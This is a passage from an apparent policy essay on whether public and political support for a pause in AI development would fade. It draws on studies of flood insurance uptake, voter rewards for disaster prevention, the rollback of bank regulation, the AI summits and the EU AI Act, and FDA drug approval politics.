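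This doesn't prove that individual homeowners forget, because people also move away and those who replace them may know nothing about the last flood. About 5.5 per cent of a typical county's residents were new each year, and Gallagher found that this turnover could produce the same pattern even if nobody forgot. The evidence that it did is mixed. Purchases fell back quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, but counties with a lot of migration did not differ significantly from counties with little. A pause would face similar turnover, since every election brings in voters and legislators who were not paying attention when it began.

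Federal disaster aid rules also help explain why flood insurance purchases rise after a disaster and then fall. Households that accept a federal grant after a flood must hold flood insurance, whether or not they are worried. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, studied the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010 and found that purchases rose by 7.2 per cent after a hurricane and returned to normal within three years. Once she accounted for the policies that aid recipients had to buy, the rise in voluntary purchases was only 1.5 per cent. Much of the rise and fall therefore came from the insurance requirement taking effect and then expiring, rather than from fear that faded.

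I would not discard Gallagher's result, because aid rules can't easily explain why people in communities that weren't flooded bought more insurance after watching a flood on television. *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households* also suggests that people's level of worry really changed.

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023) studied places where flood insurance is voluntary. Purchases rose by 7 per cent in the year after a flood disaster, but this effect had disappeared after five years. The increase was substantially larger where there had also been a flood the year before.

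### Why the increase lasted at the edge of the flood zone

Hurricane Sandy flooded much of New York's coast in October 2012. Official maps mark a flood zone where the yearly chance of flooding is at least 1 per cent, and many homeowners inside it must have flood insurance. In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) found that the rise in flood insurance after Sandy disappeared after three years inside this zone but lasted just outside it.

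An earlier version, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024), reports that Sandy flooded 87 per cent of the houses in the flood zone and 32 per cent of those within 250 metres of it. Before the storm, neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone had about 76 flood insurance policies for every 100 buildings, compared with 26 in neighbourhoods mostly in the 250-metre strip. The storm added about 17 policies per 100 buildings in the strip, and the increase remained in 2021, when the data end.

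Inside the zone, between 50 and 70 per cent of the extra policies were a cheap kind that aid recipients had to keep for three years. After that, the only replacement was a much more expensive policy, and most dropped their cover. In the strip, people bought nearly all of the extra policies by choice, at about 400 dollars a year. Purchases there rose more where more houses had flooded. New draft flood maps released in 2013 could also have alarmed people, but Petkov and Ortega found no sign that they caused the increase.

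Their explanation is that people in the strip learned something new from Sandy. Many had probably never flooded before and had thought they were safe, whereas people in the zone already knew about the risk. This is the best evidence against the idea that worry always fades, since homeowners kept paying for nine years although nobody required them to.

The low price probably helped as well. People in the zone lost their cheap policies just when their insurance lapsed, so the comparison can't show how long their worry would have lasted at 400 dollars a year. The evidence also comes from only one storm in one city. It does show that people can keep up a precaution for a long time if an event surprises them and the precaution is cheap. A serious AI incident could surprise people, but it is much more doubtful that they would see a pause as a small sacrifice, and the sacrifice would probably grow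 as the forgone benefits did.

### Fear of something that has not happened

Flood studies measure how people forget a disaster that has happened. But fear of an AI catastrophe rests on forecasts, expert testimony and smaller incidents, so it could fade quite differently.

In Gallagher's formula, *S* is always zero if there has been no catastrophe, so all of the fear comes from the starting belief, *α* and *β*. Suppose someone accepts a forecast of a 10 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, again with *α* = 1 and *β* = 9. After ten quiet years, a person with a perfect memory would put the chance at 5 per cent. Someone who forgets old years at the earlier rate but still remembers the forecast would put it at 6.9 per cent, and would never go much lower, because only the last few quiet years count for them. If they also forget the forecast at that rate, their estimate drops to 1.9 per cent.

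So forgetting can slow the loss of fear if people forget the quiet years, or speed it up if they forget the warnings. (All three people also mistakenly treat years under a pause as a fair test of the danger.) Experts can repeat a warning whenever they like, unlike a flood, but a warning repeated every year without anything happening may convince fewer people each time.

The television viewers in dry communities are the closest match to the public's position on AI, since they knew about the flood only from the news. Their reaction was a third as strong as that of people in flooded places, but it stayed at around 3 per cent for five years. If news of AI incidents worked the same way, it would influence fewer people than a disaster would, but its effect would still last through a pause of a year or two like the one Amodei has in mind. This comparison probably overstates the effect of AI news,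 because the viewers already knew that floods destroy houses.

New incidents could also renew the fear before it fades. Suppose each incident raises worry by one unit, which fades evenly over five years, and these effects add up. With an incident every two years, worry never falls below 0.8 units. With one every six years, it disappears before the next incident. The finding that consecutive floods have a larger effect gives this some support, and the incidents might not need to be very relevant, given how little relevance mattered to the television viewers. Slovic argued that an accident with a poorly understood technology can alarm people far more than its harm would suggest, because they see it as a sign of worse to come. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but had enormous consequences for the industry. But harmless near misses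 can also reassure people, so not every incident would increase worry.

A working pause would also reduce the number of reminders that AI is dangerous, and the better it worked, the fewer there would be. It would stop or slow the arrival of new models, which keep AI in the news and give people new abilities to worry about. Incidents with existing models would continue, but developers would have time to fix the most common faults.

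The events of 2026 don't show how long the fear would last. Concern inside the industry lasted for more than four months after the Hugging Face breach in July, but AI was advancing rapidly the whole time, so there was no quiet period in which concern might have faded. Early December was also less than five months after the breach, and in the flood data worry was still near its peak that soon after a flood.

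Counts of news stories or internet searches would show how quickly the public lost curiosity about a danger, but not whether people still believed in it. Searching is free, and people can stop because they have made up their minds. The viewers in Gallagher's study kept paying for extra insurance for years, presumably long after the evening news had stopped covering the flood.

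## Why governments and companies stop paying for prevention

The people who have the power to end a pause don't always want what the public wants. A president may drop a precaution that voters like but give no credit for, and a chief executive may drop one because a competitor has. Prevention can therefore lose its funding or legal force while most people still think it is a good idea.

American spending on natural disasters is a well-studied example. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and about $195 million a year on preparing for disasters.

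### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters encouraged this imbalance. They compared federal spending in about 3,100 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted the spending by programme into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families, and preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning.

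A simple comparison between counties would mislead, because places that get a lot of disaster money differ in many other ways from places that don't. Healy and Malhotra instead compared each county with itself over time:

vote share = county effect + year effect + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote share

Vote share refers to the president's party. Damage and spending are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. *β*₂ and *β*₃ then show whether the president's party did better than usual where spending had been higher than usual.

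Raising relief spending from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for roughly every 27,000 dollars. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. This might explain why preparedness spending won no votes, since nearly all of it pays for things like levees that protect a whole area. But only 0.4 per cent of it went to individuals, which was too little for a good test of this explanation.

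Healy and Malhotra ruled out some other explanations. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was not just that a successor got the credit. Large projects did no better with voters than small ones. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the full three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting what had happened earlier in the term.

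They also estimated the cost of neglecting preparedness. Counties that had spent 1 per cent more on it over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105 per cent less damage in the current one. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars per cycle, so that reduction saved about 49.4 million dollars. One per cent of preparedness spending was 6.7 million dollars, so each dollar prevented about 7.37 dollars of damage in a single cycle.

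A levee goes on working after that, although it wears out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent a year and wear of 6 per cent a year, or about 17 and 26 per cent over four years. The value of a dollar of preparedness is then:

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15 dollars

This adds up the savings in every later cycle: about 5 dollars in the first, 3.39 in the second, and so on.

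The 15-dollar figure is much less certain than it looks. The margin of error on the 0.105 per cent alone gives a range of about 3 to 27 dollars. The figure is also an average over past projects, and governments presumably did the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would probably achieve less. Still, even 3 dollars would be a good return, and voters gave presidents no reason to seek it.

French mayors seem to face the same incentive. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that prevention plans substantially reduced the damage disasters did to municipal budgets, but that voters didn't reward mayors for them at the next election.

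### What voters say they want

Voters may want prevention even if they don't reward it at elections. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide 100 million dollars between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparation, a far larger share than the federal government did.

Respondents gave about $44 million to preparedness on average, and about $5 million more if they had first read that greater investment in it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. So people did respond to the benefits and costs of prevention, but surprisingly little given how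 large the differences were.

Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no keener on preparing than anyone else. The result was the same whether they identified those people from respondents' own accounts or from official records of damage and injuries. This seems at odds with the flood insurance data, in which a flood led people to buy protection. Perhaps a flood makes people protect their own house without changing what they think the government should do. If so, a frightening AI incident might change how people use AI more than it changes their view of a pause.

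Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found stronger support for prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

Survey respondents often agree with anything that sounds sensible, so Gilens and colleagues tested in several ways how firmly they held their views. Before mentioning prevention, the researchers asked respondents to write down their thoughts about disaster spending, and 30 per cent brought up prevention. Opposing arguments lowered support for prevention only modestly. The researchers also described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention. The share who would definitely vote for this governor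 was 9.9 percentage points higher than for one who had not increased prevention spending. The same comparison for relief spending showed a gain of only 1.5 points.

They also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters on general-election ballots. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. This is weak evidence, because one more defeat would have put the rate below 75 per cent. Legislators also choose when to hold these votes. California's flood-protection measure passed with 64 per cent of the vote in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, and its supporters cited Katrina in the argument printed for voters.

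Gilens and colleagues repeated part of the survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid. Respondents still put prevention ahead of relief, but in two years support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice the 3.0-point fall for relief. The researchers reasonably emphasise how much support remained. The larger fall for prevention is also relevant to whether a pause would last, although two surveys can't establish a trend.

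### Why voters might want prevention and still not reward it

Both sets of results can be right if voters value prevention but don't know who provided it. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done. In a real election, hardly anyone knows that a federal grant improved the drains. Suppose a project would win the votes of 10 per cent of the people who heard about it, but only 1 per cent of voters did. The president's party would gain 0.1 percentage points, too little for Healy and Malhotra to have detected. They had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test this explanation.

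Voters may reward prevention more when they can see it. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs most American disaster programmes, gave 57 communities grants of 500,000 or 1 million dollars through a scheme called Project Impact. It worked openly with local businesses and community leaders, which made the effort easier to notice. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck one of the areas the scheme had helped to prepare.

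Politicians may also misread voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. A legislator who believes this won't advertise a new levee, so voters won't hear about it, and the next election will seem to confirm the belief.

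Voters may also withhold support for prevention even when they understand the situation. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. A politician who spends heavily on prevention may be protecting the public or serving private interests, and the results won't show which for many years. In the model, fully rational voters know that the government is spending too little on prevention, but would punish a politician who spent more. Many people could have the same suspicion about an AI pause, especially if the leading companies asked for it, since a pause could protect those companies from competitors.

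An AI pause would get more public attention than a levee does. Healy and Malhotra note that governments invested heavily in airport security, which travellers can see, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An elected leader could likewise get credit for a pause while people were afraid. But people would also know whom to blame for its downsides, and they would never see the disaster it had prevented. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short says that voters are unlikely to turn against prevention if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the suffering it would avoid. A long AI pause could easily fail the first two conditions.

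### The prevention cycle

Governments do sometimes spend a great deal on prevention, usually just after a disaster. Bas Heerma van Voss named the pattern the "prevention cycle" in the European Journal of Risk Regulation (2023). It has four phases:

1. Preventive effort is low and fairly steady.
2. A disaster captures public attention, and the government quickly spends more or tightens the rules.
3. As memories fade, the government gradually cuts the spending or relaxes the rules.
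4. Effort settles at a low level again, though not necessarily the old one.

One idea is that the public demands some precautions, rejects others as wasteful, and leaves officials free to decide on the rest. After a disaster, people demand more precautions and reject fewer, but this effect fades as they forget.

American spending on counterterrorism rose from 16 billion dollars in 2001, less than 1 per cent of the federal budget, to 260 billion in 2008, or 8.7 per cent. Much of this money paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so the later fall in spending partly reflects the end of large military operations. Domestic spending is a better test. It peaked at 2.2 per cent of the budget in 2008, roughly five times its earlier level, and had fallen only to 1.8 per cent by 2017. Public worry about terrorism had returned to its long-term trend within about a decade, so most of the extra domestic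 spending outlasted the fear that had produced it. The federal agencies that Peters and Hogwood counted also tended to outlast the concern that created them.

Flood prevention has a much shorter cycle. A federal grant programme for reducing future disaster damage made its largest awards in 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, and awards jumped again in 2016 and 2017, which were also deadly years. The programme's rules would produce this pattern even if nobody forgot the danger, because a president's disaster declaration helps to release the money.

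Opinion in New Orleans also seemed to change quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named hurricane and flood protection as their top concern. The first survey counted two choices and the second only one, so the figures do not show a collapse from 30 to 2 per cent, though people often cite them that way. Engineers had also repaired many of the levees by 2008, which gave people a good reason to worry more about other problems.

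After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a large programme to improve the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. An AI pause could also weaken without being repealed if a government left the inspection agency understaffed for years.

Heerma van Voss gives both bad and good causes for the cycle. The bad ones are politicians who act only while voters are watching, election terms too short for prevention's benefits to appear, and the availability heuristic. The good ones are that rebuilding is a cheap time to add protection, that a recent disaster can be real evidence of higher risk, and that calming public fear has some value in itself. He doubts the good causes fully explain the cycle, because the swings are so expensive, but he doesn't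 measure how much each cause contributes.

The good reasons for cutting spending on prevention would justify smaller cuts during an AI pause, because there would be nothing to rebuild, and quiet years under a working pause are poor evidence that the risk has fallen. Not every country goes through this cycle. The Netherlands has kept up its flood defences for decades, and Japan its earthquake precautions. But both countries face a danger that everyone accepts, and neither has to give up a promising new technology to stay safe.

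### How Congress loosened its rules for banks

Most of the examples so far concern spending, but an AI pause would restrict companies. The rules that the United States adopted after the 2008 financial crisis are a closer comparison. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

In May 2018, Congress raised that threshold to 250 billion dollars. The House approved the change 258 to 159, according to Fortune's *Biggest Rollback of Bank Rules Since Dodd-Frank Clears House* (2018). The Senate had passed it 67 to 31, with 16 Democrats in favour, according to the letter carriers' union NALC.

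Supporters said the original law had gone too far. According to a Congressional Research Service summary of the new law, the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, some observers considered parts of the earlier rules an "overcorrection" and unduly burdensome. Smaller banks complained about the cost of complying. Maxine Waters, the leading Democrat on the House committee responsible, was willing to help community banks but said in a statement in Fortune before the vote that the bill went far beyond that.

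Fortune attributes the bill to years of lobbying by the financial industry. Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because the banks had lobbied for years before they succeeded. By 2018, the country also had a president who had promised to cut back Dodd-Frank, and the crisis was ten years old. The Democratic votes suggest that the time since the crisis mattered. Several of the Democratic senators who voted for the bill were about to face re-election in states that Trump had won, and they evidently didn't expect voters to punish them for helping banks, which would have been a very risky assumption in 2010.

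Congress kept the strict rules for the eight largest and most interconnected American banks and gave most of the relief to mid-sized banks. An AI pause might loosen in the same way. A legislature could keep the pause but raise the size above which a training run needs permission, and describe the change as help for small developers.

Even after a failure, it can be hard to prove that loosening a precaution was a mistake. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about 209 billion dollars in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure and put the bank's own board and managers first among those at fault, but it also found that rule changes since 2018 had lowered the bank's requirements for capital and ready cash. According to the review, higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses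 played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

### Who would lose from an AI pause

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. In an invented example, a pause costs ten companies 5 billion dollars each and reduces a risk for 300 million people by an amount worth 500 dollars to each. The public gains 150 billion dollars and the companies lose 50 billion, so the pause is worth having. But each company can sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it, while it makes no sense for a citizen to spend even 500 dollars defending it. One person's effort will hardly change the result, and people benefit from the pause whether or not they helped defend it.

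James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Laws with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits are the hardest to pass. Wilson thought they usually needed a crisis or scandal, and someone skilled at using it to rouse the public. After such a law passes, the public loses interest, but the industry still has lawyers to fight it.

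An AI pause mostly fits this description. Chip makers would sell fewer chips, and data centre builders would have less work. Developers that have borrowed heavily, or promised investors rapid growth, could find it hard to pay for what they already own. A developer slightly behind the leader would lose its chance to catch up. These companies would know from the first day that the pause was hurting them, while people it saved from a catastrophe would never know they had benefited.

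But the AI industry is more divided than the banks were. The leading developers might keep their lead under a pause, and the heads of two of them proposed limits themselves in 2026. Insurers and banks might also want to avoid a large AI accident. Households next to a planned data centre also have a concentrated interest in stopping it, and they can organise easily because there are few of them. Olson's theory therefore predicts that local limits on data centres will be easier to defend than a national limit on training, even though the national limit is more relevant to catastrophic risk.

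The companies could also quickly withdraw their support. A chief executive who favours a common limit wants every competitor to obey it. If one company seems to be cheating, the others have to choose between losing money and ending the agreement. Their fear of AI may even push them to race, because each may trust itself with the technology more than it trusts the others.

### Opposition that did not wait for fear to fade

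In September 2026, within weeks of the first calls from inside the industry to slow AI development, President Trump rejected the idea. He cited competition with China and said the feared outcomes would not happen. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with the calls.

Different things would weaken each of Trump's two reasons. If a president doesn't believe in the danger, a convincing demonstration or a serious accident might change that. But competition with China can lead even a frightened president to reject a pause. Suppose a president thinks advanced AI carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe whoever builds it, and expects China to build it soon after the United States stops. An American pause would then delay the risk a little without removing much of it, and would leave China with the more powerful systems. A treaty that both sides could verify would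 change this calculation, but more fear on its own might not.

Huang's position fits Olson's account, since Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips that developers use for training, but that financial interest doesn't make him wrong. Someone who has spent a career building a technology may be sincerely optimistic about it, and supporters of a slowdown have interests too.

None of this looks like fading fear, since the Hugging Face breach had happened only about two months earlier. Some of the people with the most power over a pause had never supported one, so their support could not have faded. Their views instead affect whether a pause could begin, and whether it could survive an election that brought them to office.

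Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, had raised another doubt in March 2026, before the breach. He argued that people support a pause for different reasons and that their coalition would not have lasting influence. That month's data-centre bill, for example, unites people who fear extinction with people who worry about jobs, electricity prices and the environment. An opponent could win over some of these groups separately. A company could pay for its own power plant to reassure people worried about their bills, and a government could offer workers retraining or cash. Each deal would leave fewer people defending the pause. Those who fear a catastrophe would probably be the last, because only safety would satisfy them.

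A supporter of a pause could reply that most lasting political coalitions have mixed motives. The economist Bruce Yandle's example is the American ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because they sold more when the shops were shut. Mixed motives can even help a pause survive as fear fades, because some of those motives don't depend on fear.

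Which of them is right probably depends on how well the pause matches its supporters' motives. A ban on new data centres gives every member of the coalition something, but a limit on the capabilities of new models does very little for someone worried about electricity and would have to rely mainly on people who fear the models. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest against the kind of pause that the AI companies discussed later in 2026. But those proposals depend less on a mass coalition than on a small number of executives and researchers who share a motive and can act together as long as they trust each other.

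### The summits and the AI Act

Two large commitments on AI safety weakened within a few years of being made. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set in advance. This was in effect a promise to pause under certain conditions.

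France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and used it to announce more than 100 billion euros of investment in AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. India held a summit a year later and called it the AI Impact Summit.

Fading fear could explain some of this. By early 2025, hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots for two years without a disaster, and the warnings of 2023 may have sounded stale. But the Paris summit came only 15 months after Bletchley, and rivalry and a change of government explain the timing better. American voters had elected a president who opposed his predecessor's AI rules and revoked the main order in his first week. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close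 to the best American ones, and many officials concluded that the race was tighter than they had thought. France wanted investment and feared falling behind both countries.

The European Union's AI Act is a tougher test because it is a law rather than a declaration. It came into force in August 2024, and its requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

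The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This was true, but the EU could have dealt with the problem through a short delay or temporary guidance. The heads of more than 40 large European companies had asked that July for a two-year postponement. Officials also worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, a worry that a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had done much to spread.

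The Commission's proposal did not postpone the duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which include assessing the risk of large-scale accidents. Those duties had begun to apply in August 2025, and they would have been the natural ones to drop if officials had mainly stopped fearing a catastrophe. Officials instead delayed the rules that affect the largest number of ordinary businesses. The best explanation for that choice is lobbying over the cost of compliance, with the argument about rivalry making it easier to defend.

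Neither case required much sacrifice compared with a real pause. The summits required only signatures from governments, and the postponed parts of the AI Act would have meant paperwork and some delay for most companies. A pause would require the same governments and companies to give up far more, so rivalry and lobbying would be stronger obstacles from the start, and supporters would need the public to stay afraid enough to counter that pressure.

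## When people notice the benefits a pause withholds

The claim that support for an AI pause would fade assumes that people would notice the benefits they were forgoing. There is good reason to doubt this, because people rarely miss gains they never had, and most of the benefits a pause withholds would be of that kind. They could therefore go almost as unnoticed as a catastrophe that didn't happen.

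### Gains that never arrive

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat described the problem in an 1850 essay on what is seen and what is not seen. A boy breaks a shopkeeper's window, and the neighbours console themselves that the glazier will earn six francs from the repair. They see the glazier at work but not the shoemaker who would have sold the shopkeeper a pair of shoes for the same money, and the shoemaker himself doesn't know he lost a sale.

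A patient whom an unbuilt AI model would have helped is in the shoemaker's position. She dies of a disease that has always killed people, and neither her family nor her doctor connects her death to a limit on training runs.

People also tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills. The vaccine saves lives overall if it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many people rejected it at much lower death rates, and some would accept no deaths from it.

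Once a pause is in force, omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from not acting, helps keep it there. People would tend to blame an official more for lifting the pause just before an accident than for keeping it as patients die. Before a pause begins, the bias works against it, because imposing a ban is an act and letting companies carry on is not.

Loss aversion should also make a pause easier to support if it leaves existing products alone. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky estimated that people weigh a loss roughly twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would take for it. The typical answer was about 7 dollars. Other students, offered a choice between a mug and cash, typically chose the cash once it reached about 3 dollars. Both groups were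 choosing between a mug and money, but only the first group felt they were giving something up. By the same logic, people should mind losing a chatbot they use far more than never getting an equally useful one.

The protection may not last, because people can come to feel that they own something they have only been promised. Someone who has read for years that AI will soon cure most diseases may count on those cures and feel a delay as a loss.

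### Why regulators get blamed for bad drugs and not for late ones

Drug regulators have for decades withheld potentially useful drugs for the sake of safety. They can err by approving a harmful or useless drug or by holding back a good one. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, and legislators hold hearings about them, but people who die waiting for a good drug are hard to distinguish from others who die of the same illness.

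The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) owes much of its reputation to refusing to approve a harmful drug. Around 1960 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 President Kennedy gave her a medal, and Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs work. Few officials, if any, seem to have become famous for approving a good drug early.

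The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in the 1970s that the 1962 law had reduced the flow of new drugs by about 60 per cent and delayed others by two years or more, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* notes. He also found no measurable improvement in safety, according to *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an essay that attributes many deaths to regulatory delay. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of being approved. The essay reports that for pancreatic cancer, weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one would raise the acceptable chance to about 24 to 28 per cent, because patients who will soon die anyway lose much more by missing a good drug than by taking a useless one.

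The essay is one-sided, and Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much, since the flow of new drugs also slowed in Britain. But even a fraction of his estimate would be a large loss, and the requirement to prove that drugs work has lasted for more than 60 years. This is fairly strong evidence that people can tolerate a restriction for a long time if they can't see the benefits they are losing.

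People may protest little about a forgone benefit even when experts have measured it. In the 1970s, William Wardell, a pharmacologist who documented what he called the "drug lag" between the United States and other countries, estimated that wider use of beta-blockers, heart drugs that British doctors already prescribed, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Nobody marched on the FDA to demand them, and most Americans who died of heart attacks had never heard of them. Their families couldn't have known whether one of the drugs would have saved them. The caution also had some benefit, because one of the British drugs, practolol, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

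### What makes a missing benefit visible

Some restrictions do provoke an outcry over what they withhold, most clearly when people already have the product. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin, the sweetener in most American diet drinks, after studies linked it to bladder cancer in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress blocked the ban that year.

People also notice when another country has something they lack. The Heritage Foundation reported that some Americans with serious illnesses had begun travelling abroad for drugs that the FDA had not approved. People can notice a benefit that no country sells if they know that it exists and that someone is withholding it, as with an experimental drug in a trial they can't join. The benefit is easier to notice when the people who need it are organised, because scattered patients can each assume that they are alone.

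AIDS patients in the 1980s met all these conditions except the first. They had never had an effective treatment, but they knew the names of experimental drugs, and some bought unapproved medicines from Mexico and Japan. Many lived in the same few neighbourhoods of New York and San Francisco. Anthony Fauci, who led American government research on infectious diseases, describes in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* a system in which patients could not get a drug outside a trial and approval took several years. He thinks this system worked well for other diseases, but that activists rightly saw it was ill-suited to HIV.

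In 1987 the writer Larry Kramer and others founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. The rules changed quickly. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* lists a 1987 reform that let patients get experimental drugs outside trials, a 1988 "fast-track" scheme for faster approval, and another access scheme, the parallel track, in 1990. According to *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, the activists' confrontations with officials sped up approvals by two years or more and won patients seats on the agencies' decision-making bodies.

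The activists were not the only cause. The Reagan administration already wanted lighter regulation, and the 1987 reform came only about two months after ACT UP began. Broader evidence comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's study of FDA drug review times between 1977 and 2000, which found shorter reviews for diseases with wealthy advocacy groups and a lot of media coverage. Many small groups had less influence, perhaps because they struggled to coordinate. Elected officials seemed to matter less than the media.

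Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies of these non-trial factors published since 1990, more than half of them from two research programmes. Most measured how fast the FDA decided rather than what it decided, so there is little evidence that outside pressure changes which drugs it approves. Some individual cases are striking, though. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after strong lobbying by patients and despite a negative vote from its advisers.

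The AIDS activists won exceptions for dying patients to the requirement to prove that drugs work. The requirement itself remained, but the exceptions grew. The fast track now covers epilepsy, depression and diabetes, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* describes a 2018 law that lets some seriously ill patients, without FDA involvement, take drugs that have passed only the first phase of testing. *The Ethic of Access* cites ACT UP as a precedent for giving psychiatric patients experimental psychedelics. An AI pause could loosen in the same way, starting with an exception that hardly anyone would want to refuse.

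Patients who win early access to a treatment don't always benefit from it. In the 1990s, breast cancer activists pressed insurers to pay for very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. Thousands of women went through this gruelling treatment before trials found it no better than standard treatment. Visible demand is therefore a poor guide to how much good a restriction prevents, and the heart patients who said nothing may have lost far more.

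### Models people have and models nobody has built

Companies could still make existing models cheaper and find new uses for them during a pause on development, because those models would remain in use. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a visit to a doctor (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A limit on training larger models would not affect this pilot.

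During a pause, patients could not name the drugs that a model would have found had it been trained, whereas an AIDS patient in 1988 could name the drug he wanted. The economic cost could also be enormous and still hard to see. If the next generation of models allowed companies to automate work worth, for illustration, another 1 per cent of the American economy, each month of delay would cost about 25 billion dollars, but no household would get a bill for its share. This hidden cost would probably grow as models improved, so a pause that began later might be harder to sustain than one that began now.

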